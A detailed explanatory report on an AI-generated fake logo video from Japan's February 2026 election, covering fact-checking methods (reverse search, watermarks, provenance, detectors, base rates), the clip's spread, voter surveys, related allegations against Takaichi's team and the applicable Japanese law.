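Published fact-checks make visual inspection look somewhat more effective than it is. A fake with a frozen shadow is easier to catch and explain than one without visible errors, and fakes that nobody questions are never checked. The 16 suspected AI cases from the election are therefore a poor guide to how often forgers still make such mistakes. A clip could be fake even if its shadows move and its captions stay on top.

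## How to confirm a fake when the picture gives no clear answer

If the maker of the logo clip had noticed the still shadow and the misplaced caption, they could have regenerated the video until both errors were gone. The video would still have been fake, but fact-checkers would have needed evidence from outside the picture. Press accounts mention no findings other than these two errors. No published account describes a search for the clip's source picture, a watermark test or a detector result, though fact-checkers may have tried all three without reporting it.

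Viewers also see artifacts in genuine footage. In *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated*, Thompson (2026) examined a supposed glitch in a speech by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whose shirt cuffs kept appearing and disappearing. This happened because he was moving his hands on and off the lectern, and his jacket sleeves slid back whenever he stretched out his arms. The speech was also broadcast live. This is a better argument than the one about how his sleeves moved, which people can dispute, because a live broadcast leaves recordings with viewers who had no part in making the clip.

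### Searching for the source picture

A reverse image search finds web pages that contain an uploaded picture or a similar one. The search engine turns the uploaded picture into a long list of numbers describing its shapes, colours and objects, then looks for pictures with similar lists. For a video, fact-checkers usually pause it at several points and upload those frames.

In May 2026, the JFC used Google Lens to check a video that supposedly showed China tearing down a mosque. The search led to footage of workers demolishing an Indonesian amusement park because it had violated its land-use permit. Another search showed that a supposed riot in Paris by the children and grandchildren of immigrants was football fans celebrating a title. Both videos were real footage with false descriptions, so the search engine could find earlier copies.

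A generated video has no earlier copy, but the still it started from may have one. The first frame of the logo clip would be the best one to upload to a reverse image search, because an image-to-video generator departs further from the still as the clip goes on. A useful result would be a photograph from 16 January that matched the frame in the folds of the jackets, the tilt of the heads and the position of the hands, because two men don't stand in exactly the same way twice. If everything matched except the emblem, one image would have to be an altered copy of the other, and a news agency's dated original would show which.

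The search can easily fail. The source may be a screenshot of a television broadcast that no website has published, or the forger may have cropped it, mirrored it or used the generator to redraw it. Copies of a popular fake also fill the results. Failing to find the source is therefore not evidence that a clip is genuine.

### Comparing the clip with the press conference

Even without the exact source picture, a fact-checker could have compared the clip with a full recording of the press conference, photographs from the same day and the logo the party published. They could have found the moment when Noda and Saito present the panel and compared the logo on it with the emblem in the clip.

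Comparing the logo clip with other records is the strongest check, mainly because the event was so public. Noda and Saito spoke in the Diet in front of reporters and photographers from competing organisations. A forger who alters one clip cannot also alter the archives of AFP, Jiji Press, the television stations and Komeito. The party was also the best authority on its own logo, which anyone could look up. A voter could repeat the comparison in a minute without special software or knowing how to analyse shadows. The check would still work against better video generators, since even a perfectly realistic fake would show the wrong logo.

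The JFC used this kind of comparison three months after the election. On 29 April 2026 an infantry regiment of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force published a new logo on X. On 7 May an X account of the Chinese military attacked the design as proof that Japan had abandoned its principle of using force only in self-defence. The attached picture showed an elephant in human form with a skull. The JFC compared it with the regiment's own post and found that someone had altered the logo. By 12 May the Chinese post had more than 150,000 views, and some people who replied believed the picture was genuine.

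The method is older than generative AI. In 2021 a video seemed to show Japan's prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, wearing a red hat and holding a "Trump 2024" sign beside the US vice-president, Kamala Harris. Putterman (2021), in *No, the prime minister of Japan didn’t hold a Trump 2024 sign*, found that someone had manipulated the footage and that Suga had no hat or sign at the meeting. The results table with the invented candidate Troy could be checked the same way. Annie Lab explained in *No, ‘hip hop geek’ Troy did not run or win a seat* (2026) that the table's maker had taken a screenshot of the newspaper Nikkei's website and replaced a real politician with Troy.

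Checking a suspect video against a real recording works only if the event was recorded, and some fakes show events for which no recording exists. In the week before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a fake video seemed to show a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine threatening campaign staff. Nobody films every conversation in a campaign office, so the candidate could not produce a real recording for comparison. Someone defending the logo clip could similarly claim that it showed a rehearsal or a rejected design, but they would then be conceding that the red emblem was not the party's logo.

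The comparison also doesn't show who made the clip or with what tool. It is unclear from the press accounts whether anyone tried it, but it was probably the quickest way for a political journalist to recognise the fake, since many had seen the real logo on 16 January.

### Tracing the earliest post

Tracing a clip to its first appearance can show which account posted it, when, and with what wording. Fact-checkers search each platform for the same frames and phrases and work backwards by date. On X, they can calculate the posting time from the ID number in the post's address. Dividing the ID by 2²², dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970.

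Sometimes the first post contains the answer. In May 2026, users in Japan shared a video of yellow powder on a lake and called the powder radioactive uranium. The JFC found the original poster, who had described it as birch pollen.

Nobody has published such a trail for the logo clip. A genuine broadcast recording should lead back to a television station on or soon after 16 January. A trail that ended at an anonymous account days later would be good evidence of a fake, though weaker evidence than the wrong logo.

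Investigators often cannot trace a video to its first post. Users download it and upload it again, which gives it a new date, and a clip may move from TikTok to X through a private chat. Posts also disappear from public view. One Japanese user restricted access to a post with a fake news picture within three weeks, after it had received more than 1.11 million views.

### Watermarks

That picture seemed to come from a news programme. It showed a foreign-looking man and captions saying that a New Year's visit to a shrine leads to discrimination. The image contained SynthID, a watermark that identified it as the output of an OpenAI tool, so the JFC did not have to rely on visual errors.

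Google DeepMind developed SynthID, a watermark that an AI tool adds to a picture, video or sound file while generating it. The watermark is a pattern of tiny changes throughout the file that people can't see or hear. Google designed it to survive cropping, filters and compression, according to Furuta. A matching program can later check whether a file contains the watermark.

Full Fact consulted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, about the video of a supposed pro-Palestinian march in Japan. His team found the SynthID watermark in both the picture and the sound, and suspected that the video was made with Google's video generator Veo 3. The watermark in the picture suggests that the footage itself was AI-generated, because someone who had only added an AI soundtrack to real footage would probably have left the watermark in the sound alone.

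Fact-checkers could have run this test on the logo clip before the vote, since Google's Gemini app had allowed users to check videos for SynthID since December 2025. A positive result would have shown that a Google tool had made or edited at least part of the clip. A negative result would have meant very little, because many other generators, including xAI's Grok, did not use SynthID. OpenAI did not announce until May 2026 that it would add the watermark to its images.

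Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. The test now covers more tools and recognises output from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. According to its description, the detector is not a general test for AI. Forgers, especially those most intent on deceiving, have reason to choose a generator that doesn't add the watermark.

A positive result also has a limit. Google told Full Fact that the watermark can't distinguish a completely generated image from an existing one modified with AI. If a newspaper had used a Google tool to sharpen a genuine photograph of Noda and Saito, it could carry the same watermark as a forgery.

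### Signed records of origin

A provenance record is information attached to a file about its origin and edits. The most widely used standard is C2PA, which camera makers, software companies and news organisations developed together. A camera or editing program calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file has not changed since the holder of the secret key signed it.

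A signed provenance record can establish who published a recording, but the signature would be equally valid on a staged scene or a photograph of a screen. Many platforms also remove the record when they process an upload, and a screenshot never contains it.

A digitally signed recording of the press conference would have been an excellent reference for comparison. The fake could not have carried a broadcaster's valid signature, but most genuine clips on social media don't carry one either, so a missing signature would not have shown that the video was fake. It would be useful evidence only if broadcasters signed nearly everything and platforms preserved the signatures. A Japanese project, Originator Profile, attaches verified information about the publisher to web content. Its developers exhibited at an internal affairs ministry event on technology against false information on 16 March 2026,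 five weeks after the vote.

### Detectors and human viewers

An AI detector works without a watermark or signature. Its developers train it on many real and generated files to find statistical differences between them. The user submits a file and receives a score, often a percentage, usually without a reason that an outsider could check.

The JFC treats such scores as supporting evidence. When a video of giant hailstones smashing an Indian town reached 3.97 million views in May 2026, the JFC first described errors in the picture, including a roof that collapsed before the ice hit it. It then added that a detector from the company Hive had rated the clip as probably AI-made. The electronics company NEC worked with the JFC, broadcasters and a University of Tokyo laboratory to test a broader tool that combined detectors with a large language model. According to NEC's report of March 2025, the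 partners wanted to measure how much work the tool saved fact-checkers, so they still expected people to do the checking.

Pangram, which makes a detector, reported 99.96% accuracy in a test on 1,200 AI images. Furuta cautioned that the figure came from the company itself and that heavy cropping can distort the result. The test also used still images rather than video, and because all of them were AI-generated, it can't show how often the detector wrongly flags real ones.

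Independent results for video are much worse. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video that had circulated on social media or that users had sent to a detection service. Freely available detectors did far worse on these videos than on the older collections researchers normally use. The best commercial detector classified about 78% of them correctly. The videos date from 2024, and detectors can lose accuracy on videos made with newer generators they weren't trained on.

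General chatbots did even worse. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation newsletter (2026) reported that ChatGPT and similar chatbots very often failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora once the visible watermark was gone. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested this with 20 videos in January 2026 and found that Grok failed in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%.

People are not much better than chance at telling AI-generated video from real video. In a test published in January 2026, the AI video company Runway showed 1,043 people 20 short clips each. Some clips were real. Runway's generator had made the others from single frames of real videos, probably much as the maker of the logo clip did. Participants were right 57.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Only about one in ten got at least 15 right, a score that is unlikely to come from luck. Runway sells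 the generator and had an interest in this result, but Diel and colleagues found almost the same average for video in 2024, when they pooled 56 earlier papers on deepfakes of all kinds.

Expertise seems to help. In *Video Reality Test* (2025), which used close-up videos of people making soothing sounds, human experts judged about 81% correctly and the best AI model only 56%. None of these studies used captioned political news, so their error rates only roughly indicate how many voters the logo clip could have fooled. The participants also knew that some clips were fake, whereas people scrolling through election news mostly aren't looking for fakes.

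### What a detector's alarm is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 election clips are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real clips. It would flag 45 fake clips and about 48 real ones.

| Hypothetical clips | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
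| All | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 93 clips, of which only 45, or 49%, are fake. Real clips outnumber fakes by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small percentage of them produces more alarms than correctly flagging nearly all of the fakes. Someone who publicly denounced every flagged clip would be wrong slightly more often than right.

The result depends heavily on what share of the submitted clips are fake. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 460 claims that fact-checkers around the world examined between 26 January and 9 February, of which 115 (25%) involved AI. If a quarter of the 1,000 hypothetical clips were fake, the same detector would flag 225 fakes and about 38 real clips, so 86% of its alarms would be correct. A newsroom that tests only suspicious clips can therefore trust an alarm more than a platform that scans every upload.

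The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a real clip (90% divided by 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18. In the first example, the odds rise from 1:19 to 18:19. A second alarm from an independent detector would raise them to 324:19, or a 94% probability. But real detectors are often trained on similar material and make the same mistakes, so a second alarm usually raises the odds by less.

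The two visible errors and the wrong emblem made it highly likely that the logo clip was fake before anyone used a detector. A detector flagging it as fake would have added little to that evidence, and a score suggesting it was real could not have outweighed the wrong logo.

### Genuine footage that AI tools called fake

One such false alarm came during the February election, when a candidate posted authentic footage of a large crowd at his rally and Grok called it AI-generated, The Decoder reported, citing the Japan Times. Many X users ask Grok questions directly under a post, so a wrong answer can appear beside the material it describes. Because a full rally is evidence of popularity, the mistake gave opponents a reason to accuse the candidate of faking the crowd.

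Specialised detectors make such mistakes too. After the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo in September 2026, a photograph circulated showing an electronic billboard that had welcomed him in Arabic as president of "the Republic of China", the formal name of Taiwan's government. The wrong name made the picture look like a joke, and some detectors rated it as probably fabricated. Annie Lab's *Cairo billboard to welcome Xi Jinping initially omitted ‘People’s’ from China’s name* established that it was genuine. AFP photographer Khaled Desouki had taken it on 31 August. Annie Lab also found a video of the same billboard on the Facebook page of the Chinese foreign ministry's office in Macao. The video showed a different temperature reading above the display, so it had been filmed at another time and was an independent record.

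The case also shows that a comparison can mislead unless the reference comes from the same moment. The missing word was on the billboard by 1 September, so anyone who compared the photograph only with pictures from the visit would have taken it for a forgery. For the logo clip, the right references are recordings of the announcement on 16 January, not pictures from a later campaign event.

Errors like these help people who want to deny real evidence, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. As the public learns that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can more plausibly call the recording fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump said that Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in an authentic rally photograph. The Japanese candidate's critics got their accusation from Grok.

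Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured the effect in *The Liar's Dividend*, a set of survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal or watched video of it, then read the politician's statement that the story was misinformation. The denial won back some support among those who had read about the scandal, but generally not among those who had watched the video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a realistic AI video, so denials may now work better against video than they did then.

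Fakes also damage trust even when nobody means to deceive. JFC (2025) noted on Bluesky that news organisations and local governments had published AI images by mistake. It thought the real danger was that people would lose confidence in information in general, and it recommended examining claims patiently rather than disbelieving everything.

### When "AI or not" is the wrong question

In his newsletter of 10 November 2026, Furuta argued that judging whether AI was involved is hard, even with good tools. His main example was a photograph from US election night a week earlier. Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, posted the picture, which showed a woman's feet, and said she had taken it at a Democratic gathering in Michigan. A fashion reporter at Vanity Fair noticed that the Chanel bag did not match any real model and that the Valentino shoes had an odd shape. Google's detector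 flagged the image as created or edited with an OpenAI tool, and Pangram's gave a similar result.

Reingold replied that she had only used ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen a real photograph. Craig Silverman of the newsletter Indicator compared the two versions and found that ChatGPT had also distorted the picture. He thought journalists shouldn't use it to edit news photographs, but he doubted that "AI-generated" was an accurate label for a picture that started as a photograph. Both detectors correctly detected that AI had been used on the file, but neither could measure how much it had changed the picture.

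Furuta pointed out that many phones already use AI to improve pictures as they take them, so a test for any use of AI would flag a large share of ordinary photographs. A looser test has to separate harmless corrections from changes of substance, and the Michigan picture shows how a request for a harmless correction can change the substance. Japan's new labelling rules, which exempt minor alterations, will require the same judgement.

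The volume of AI-made material adds to the difficulty. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, counted 289 advertisements made or altered with AI in the 2026 campaign. It said the true number was probably higher because many carried no label and some were hard to recognise by eye. Furuta also asked how a person could get a mistaken AI warning corrected quickly, which is a serious matter for a candidate whose real rally footage is flagged as fake.

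A message is not false just because it was made with AI. GMO Brand Security and NABLAS's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026), a study of social media during the February election, makes this point at the start. A party may use AI to illustrate a true statement, and logos can also be faked by hand. For the clip of Noda and Saito, it was more useful to ask whether the two men had ever presented a red, communist-style emblem as their party's logo. Viewers could check that against the recordings of 16 January, whatever tool the maker had used.

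## How far the video spread and what such fakes did to voters

Nobody has published a view count for the logo clip. Press accounts do not identify the platform where it first appeared, the account that posted it or the date. They quote no replies from people who believed it was real and mention no response from Noda, Saito or their party, the Centrist Reform Alliance.

The clip was online for at most 23 days before polling day, and perhaps for only one or two. It imitates the unveiling of the real logo, which Arab News Japan covered on 16 January, and the Japan Times described the clip on 7 February.

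The Decoder's report of rapid spread referred to fake videos and invented news in general, not to the logo clip in particular. The nearly six million views it mentions right after the clip are the total for a YouTube channel on which AI-generated grandmothers ranted about politics.

The accounts of the logo clip don't record its views, reposts or replies, and a count made now would miss any copies that users have since deleted. A detailed fact-check would probably have preserved these details. In November 2026, when the JFC examined a claim that Japanese media were ignoring a mock environmental prize given to Japan, it recorded more than 8,900 reposts and 573,000 views as of 24 November and quoted replies from people who agreed with the post.

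### The dancing video

A separate fake, a campaign broadcast altered to show Noda and Saito dancing together, had more than 1.6 million views on X when The Star reported on it on 2 February. The official campaign was then six days old, so the final count was probably higher.

Japan has roughly 100 million eligible voters, so the dancing video would have reached about 1.6% of them by that date if every view had come from a different voter. The true share on X was lower, because one person can view a video several times and some viewers were children or lived abroad. But the figure excludes anyone who saw a copy on another platform.

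The logo clip may have had a much smaller audience than the dancing video, since people of any party can find two elderly politicians dancing funny, while a communist emblem appeals mainly to those who already dislike the two men. But accusations can also spread widely, and the false post about Kyoto hotel prices got 3.39 million views. The dancing video shows that a fake of these two men could reach a large audience within days, but we can't use it to estimate how many people saw the logo clip.

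### A search through 3.5 million posts

GMO Brand Security and NABLAS tried to measure AI material across the whole campaign. Between 27 January and 7 February they searched X, TikTok and Facebook for 1,391 keywords, such as the names of parties and candidates, and collected 3,518,661 items. The total includes reposts and quotations, so it can count the same video many times.

The companies first looked for visible watermarks, such as the name of an AI tool or a broadcaster in the corner of a picture. They then looked for metadata, the hidden notes in a file about the camera, the time and later edits, but this was of little help because platforms reprocess uploads and often delete or change these notes. Finally, NABLAS used AI to estimate whether a picture or video was AI-made and whether it matched the text of the post. The companies concluded that a visible watermark was currently the most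 accurate sign of AI.

They detected no marked rise in AI fakes during the campaign. The rate for AI-generated pictures and videos, which appears to be the share of items with a visible AI watermark, rose to at most 1.46 times its level at the start. Their summary of results doesn't give the overall share of AI-made items, so the rise could have been from 1% to 1.46%, or from 10% to 14.6%.

The companies' method of finding increases also makes 1.46 seem more dramatic than it is. For each platform, they compared every pair of days from 28 January to 7 February, 55 pairs in all, and reported the pair with the largest relative increase. Even if the share had only varied randomly from day to day, the largest of those 55 differences would have looked like growth.

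The study also found that posts with AI-generated pictures or videos spread more readily on X and Facebook. This fits the complaint that platforms reward whatever attracts attention. Another possible explanation is that accounts with large followings, whose posts would have spread well anyway, used AI more often.

The study could easily have missed the logo clip. It did not cover YouTube, and it began 11 days after the real press conference. A post that showed the clip without naming a party or candidate might not have matched any keyword. Even if the search had found the clip, the companies' most reliable test might not have flagged it, because that test depends on a visible mark and no account of the clip mentions one.

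Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. GMO Brand Security's *Social Media Research Report on the February 2026 General Election* describes the firm's business as brand security, internet domains and intellectual property protection. 総務省's *令和7年度 インターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術の開発・実証事業 成果発信イベント* (2026), the programme for the internal affairs ministry's event on technology against false information, lists NABLAS among the exhibitors, with the telephone company NTT East. The finding of no marked rise does little to promote either company, which makes it more credible. Their recommendation that companies and news organisations adopt official badges is closer to what GMO Brand Security sells.

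### What fact-checkers counted

The fact-checkers' figures seem to contradict the two companies. Of the 96 election fact-checks by the JFC and other organisations, 16 dealt with suspected AI material, up from one at the upper house election seven months earlier. The JFC explainer that mentions "dancing Chudo" refers in its title to a sharp increase in AI fakes.

Both descriptions can be true, because GMO Brand Security and NABLAS compared days within one campaign, while the fact-checkers compared that campaign with an earlier one. If AI fakes were already common on 27 January and stayed common, the companies would have found no marked rise during the campaign, but the fact-checkers would have found a large rise since the earlier one.

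The number of checks also depends on how many a newsroom can produce. According to Furuta's slides, the JFC published about ten items a month when it started in 2022 and now publishes more than 40, including videos. Its editors choose claims that are spreading and that they can test, so more than 16 AI fakes may have circulated. But growth in capacity alone is unlikely to explain a rise from one AI case to 16 in seven months.

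In an election article published on 5 February, the JFC itself attributed an invented statement to Akiko Oishi of the left-wing party Reiwa Shinsengumi while checking claims from a debate between party leaders. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that staff had used generative AI to extract statements from the debate and had not compared this one with the video. The JFC corrected the article about five months later, after someone outside the organisation pointed out problems in it.

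In November the JFC apologised again and published a report and a plan to prevent similar errors. Its steering committee had also found weaknesses in how the newsroom assessed original documents, worded its verdicts and kept its records. The mistake did not concern the logo clip, but because of it voters could read an AI-invented political statement three days before the election in an article meant to protect them from false information.

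### What voters believed

Morihiro Ogasawara, a professor at Toyo University, ran the political survey closest to the event. He questioned 1,800 voters aged 18 to 79 online, from election night until 10 February, and got 1,793 valid responses. Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026) reported that 921 of them, about half, had seen or heard at least one of five false claims. Around 80% of those who encountered false information thought it was true.

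Jiji Press named three of the five claims. The best known was that flat prices had risen because foreigners were buying flats as an investment. About a quarter of all respondents had come across it, and 89.6% of those people believed it. The other two were that abolishing Japan's Children and Families Agency would free money for tax cuts, and that Saito had said some things are more important than people. About 73% of those who had come across either claim believed it.

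The logo clip is not among the three, and Jiji Press did not name the other two, so it is unclear whether Ogasawara asked about it. The closest available comparison is the false quotation, which nearly three-quarters of the people who encountered it believed. Like the clip, it presented Saito as revealing something damaging about himself. A red emblem on a party that called itself centrist was probably harder to believe than one callous sentence, but a video can seem more like direct proof than a quotation does.

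Respondents named television as a source of the false claims more often than social media.

| Where respondents met false claims | Share naming it | Share who believed the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 32.7% | 84.9% |
| News websites and apps | 22.7% | 80.3% |
| Social media | 20.0% | Not reported |
| Friends and family | Not reported | 82.4% |

Social media was not among the three channels that Jiji Press listed as having the highest rates of belief in false claims. People who saw false claims there were therefore no more likely to believe them than people who saw them on news sites. Ogasawara said television news may have helped the claims spread, and he called for careful reporting of fact-check results.

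This could have happened even if television stations did not present the claims as true. Some viewers of a housing programme that discussed foreign buyers might later have remembered hearing the false version, or a politician could have made a claim in a live debate. The respondents were also relying on memory, and people who already believe a claim may be more confident that they heard it somewhere.

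The survey also cannot show that exposure caused the belief. If 80% of people who had never heard the claim about flat prices would also have agreed with it when asked, exposure would explain only about ten percentage points of the 89.6%. Measuring the effect would require comparing the respondents with similar people who had not heard the claim. Because the survey was online, the answers may also differ from those of voters who rarely use the internet.

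The Decoder's article attributes a different figure to Shinichi Yamaguchi, a professor at the International University of Japan, that 51.5% of respondents in a survey had believed fake news to be true. The article does not identify the survey, its date, the number of respondents or the false stories involved. It also does not say whether the 51.5% refers to all respondents or only to those who had seen the stories. The figure came out before the election, so it cannot describe voters' beliefs at the end of the campaign.

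Ogasawara's 921 respondents are 51.4% of his sample, and the similarity to Yamaguchi's percentage is a coincidence. Ogasawara's figure is the share of voters who had encountered one of five claims, while Yamaguchi's concerns people who believed false stories, so the two surveys do not support each other. Without the original study, Yamaguchi's percentage provides very little information about this election and none about the logo clip.

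### Who made the clip

The maker of the logo clip is unknown. Somebody who wanted the Alliance to lose had an obvious motive, but a joker could also have made it, as could someone who wanted advertising money and did not care who won. In News On Japan's *Controversy Erupts Over Prime Minister Takaichi’s Alleged Smear Video*, commentators cited research showing that outsiders make a growing share of short political videos, and that many of them want the income from high view counts.

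Fakes also targeted Takaichi. An AI-made video of her giving a speech appeared in the campaign on 28 January, the day after the official start, according to J-CAST ニュース. OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents, describes about 400 accounts linked to China that used AI images against her. A video that damaged her main rivals would have worked against the accounts' apparent aim. They might have attacked both sides to spread distrust, but nothing connects them to the logo clip.

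The most serious accusation about campaign videos is against Takaichi's own team. In spring 2026 the weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun alleged that her team had created and spread videos attacking other candidates for the LDP leadership in 2025, including Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi, and opposition politicians in the February election. Jiji Press' *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals* (2026) reported that she denied this in the Diet on 8 May, saying her staff had told her they had shared no negative material about other candidates.

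No known report links these alleged videos to the logo clip. Both concern attacks on the opposition in the same election, but that alone does not make the accusation evidence about the clip.

The dispute grew in June, when the magazine published a recording of what it said was an online conversation between one of Takaichi's publicly paid secretaries and the man who had made the videos. Takaichi listened to it on the night of 4 June and told the Diet the next day that she could not tell whether the voice was her secretary's. News On Japan reported that she found it higher and more articulate than the voice she knew. She rejected calls for a wider investigation and said the allegations lacked credible evidence. Some observers suggested an independent analysis of the voice.

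Takaichi had earlier said that neither she nor her secretaries had any previous relationship with the man. On 10 June she acknowledged that the secretary had attended an online meeting, according to J-CAST ニュース. Yukio Edano, the CDP's founder, who had by then lost his seat, responded by asking whether the LDP could correct itself. On 19 June Takaichi told the upper house that the secretary and the man had never met in person and so were not acquainted. The online meeting is compatible with that statement, but it made her earlier denial look less complete.

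The secretary, Kinoshita, then denied in writing that he had created defamatory videos. Jiji Press' *PM Takaichi's Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026) reported on 22 July that he could not confirm whether the recording came from the online meeting or whether he had had contact with the man before the February election. Junya Ogawa, by then the Alliance's leader, replied that the scandal was far from over and demanded that Kinoshita answer questions in the Diet. At that point the magazine's central claim had been neither proved nor withdrawn.

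The quarrel also led to a manipulated picture of Hideya Sugio, a CDP member of the upper house who had been questioning the government about the allegations. On 24 June he protested on X about the photograph, which showed him at work and in which somebody had replaced his piles of documents with weekly magazines, J-CAST ニュース reported.

### What the election result can show

The Alliance fell from 167 seats to 49 in the election. The LDP gained 118, according to J-CAST ニュース, as many as the Alliance lost. Smaller parties also won and lost seats, so the Alliance's lost seats may not all have gone to the LDP.

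The Alliance's defeat does not prove that fakes sway voters, because the party had many other problems. Takaichi was popular, the Alliance was only weeks old, and its two groups of supporters had spent years voting against each other. Noda also blamed the lack of time to prepare, as 工藤 reported. Any of these could have lost the party seats even without the logo clip.

A rough calculation shows how much a single clip would have had to achieve. Suppose that one million voters saw it and 40% of them believed it. Suppose also that one in five of the believers had planned to vote for the Alliance, and that the clip put off a tenth of these. The party would have lost

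1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 8,000 votes,

or about 28 in each of the 289 constituencies. All four inputs are invented. If the true loss were ten times larger, it would still be fewer than 300 votes per constituency, enough to change only close races. The assumption that one in five believers had favoured the party may also be generous, because people who already thought of the CDP as communist were the likeliest to be convinced.

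It is therefore implausible that the logo clip alone caused most of the defeat. The clip could still have had a small effect, and many hostile posts together could have had a larger one.

An ordinary survey would not have detected a loss of 8,000 votes. When researchers compare two equal groups, a common rule of thumb for the number of people they need in each is

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the share who support the party and *d* is the difference they want to detect. In the example, the clip moved 8,000 of a million viewers, so *d* is 0.008. If *p* is 0.2, each group needs 40,000 people. Ogasawara had 921 respondents who had met a false claim and 872 who had not. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of about five percentage points.

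A larger survey would still have a problem, because people do not see political videos at random. Someone who followed accounts hostile to the Alliance was more likely to see the clip and less likely to vote for the party anyway. Lower support for the Alliance among viewers than among other voters would therefore not be enough, alone, to show that the clip changed their minds. Interviewing the same people before and after they saw it would have given better evidence, but nobody is known to have done this.

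The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test of AI in politics, though they did not isolate its effect any better. Furuta found no evidence that AI images and videos decided the outcome. Political advertisers spent more than $187 million on advertisements made or altered with AI, compared with less than $50,000 identified in the whole 2024 campaign. Republican candidates and groups accounted for over 90% of the spending, and their party lost both chambers of Congress.

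Individual races followed the same pattern. In Maine, a fake video showed the Democratic Senate candidate threatening campaign staff, and the candidate later won by more than seven points. In Wisconsin, a Republican candidate for the U.S. House lost after posting several videos that faked statements by an opponent.

Neither these results nor the Japanese one can prove whether fakes change votes. The candidate in Maine might have won by more without the video, and the Republicans might have done even worse without their advertisements. The American cases do show that using a lot of AI material does not guarantee victory. Furuta broadly accepted that the effect on who won had been limited, but warned that damage to voters' trust in candidates and elections is much harder to measure.

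## What the law and the platforms could do

In January and February 2026, Japan had no law requiring labels on AI-made political videos. But deceiving voters about a candidate was already a crime, regardless of the tool used, and since April 2025 the law had required large platforms to deal promptly with complaints about posts that damaged someone's reputation. Nobody has reported a prosecution, lawsuit or removal request over the logo clip, so how these rules apply to it has to be judged from their wording.

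### The rules before the vote

| Rule | What it covers | Maximum penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Public Offices Election Act, Article 235(2) | Publishing false matters or distorted facts about a candidate, or someone who intends to stand, in order to prevent their election | Four years in prison or a fine of 1 million yen |
| Penal Code, Article 230 (criminal defamation) | Publicly alleging facts that damage someone's reputation | Three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen |
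| Civil Code, Articles 709, 710 and 723 | Unlawfully damaging someone's reputation, on purpose or through carelessness | Damages, and a court order to restore the reputation, for example through a published correction |

Police can investigate the election offence on their own initiative, but prosecutors can bring a defamation charge only if the victim complains.

Article 235 protects people who intend to stand as well as candidates, so it doesn't matter that the clip may have appeared before official campaigning began on 27 January. Noda and Saito had founded their party to fight this election. It also doesn't matter that Komeito's politicians stood on regional lists instead of in constituencies, because elsewhere in the Act people on such lists count as "candidates for public office", as the official before-and-after text of its 2026 amendment shows.

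A separate rule bans campaigning outside the official period, with a penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen, according to a 2013 leaflet from the city of Tochigi. The leaflet defines campaigning as activity meant to get a particular candidate elected. A clip that only attacks two politicians probably doesn't qualify, unless its maker wanted to help a rival. According to a table published by Miyazaki Prefecture, anyone may work against a candidate online as long as they provide their contact details.

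It is less certain that a false party logo counts as a false matter about a candidate, and there is no known ruling on a similar clip. The article protects candidates, not parties, so a post with only a red emblem and the Alliance's name would make a weak case. The clip also showed Noda and Saito presenting the emblem, which neither did. This is most naturally read as a false matter about both men, though a defence lawyer could argue that only the party's design was false.

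Under settled law, prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant knew the content was false and wanted to prevent someone's election. The maker of the clip invented the scene, so he must have known it was false, but his purpose would be harder to prove. Someone who made it for advertising income could say that he did not care who won. A voter who shared it believing it was real did not commit the offence.

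Article 235 has no exception for satire. An obvious parody can still escape punishment, because it doesn't present anything as fact and its maker may not be trying to stop anyone's election. That defence looks weak for a clip that resembled a news broadcast. If the original post carried a parody label, someone who reposted the clip without the label could be in more legal trouble than the person who made it.

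Defamation is the more doubtful charge. The Japanese Communist Party is legal and has seats in the Diet, so calling a politician a communist does not automatically lower his standing. Noda and Saito could argue more convincingly that the clip made them look dishonest, since they had promised voters a centrist party, but this is also open to interpretation.

All these cases need a defendant. A victim can ask a court to order a platform to identify who sent a post, but the process usually takes far longer than a 12-day campaign. The criminal and civil rules could have punished the maker after the vote but were unlikely to stop the clip before it.

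### Asking a platform to remove the clip

The platform law, in force since 1 April 2025, was the faster route. *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案 収益化停止やAI画像の警告表示 総務省が意見募集* (春夏冬, 2026) lists the nine companies with the heaviest duties, including X, TikTok, Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. These companies must offer a clear way to request removal, investigate requests without delay and normally tell the applicant within seven days whether they will remove the post. They must also employ specialists to investigate complaints. The ministry's draft of the detailed rules required only one specialist per service, and Osaka Prefecture objected that one person could rarely know both the law and Japanese society well enough.

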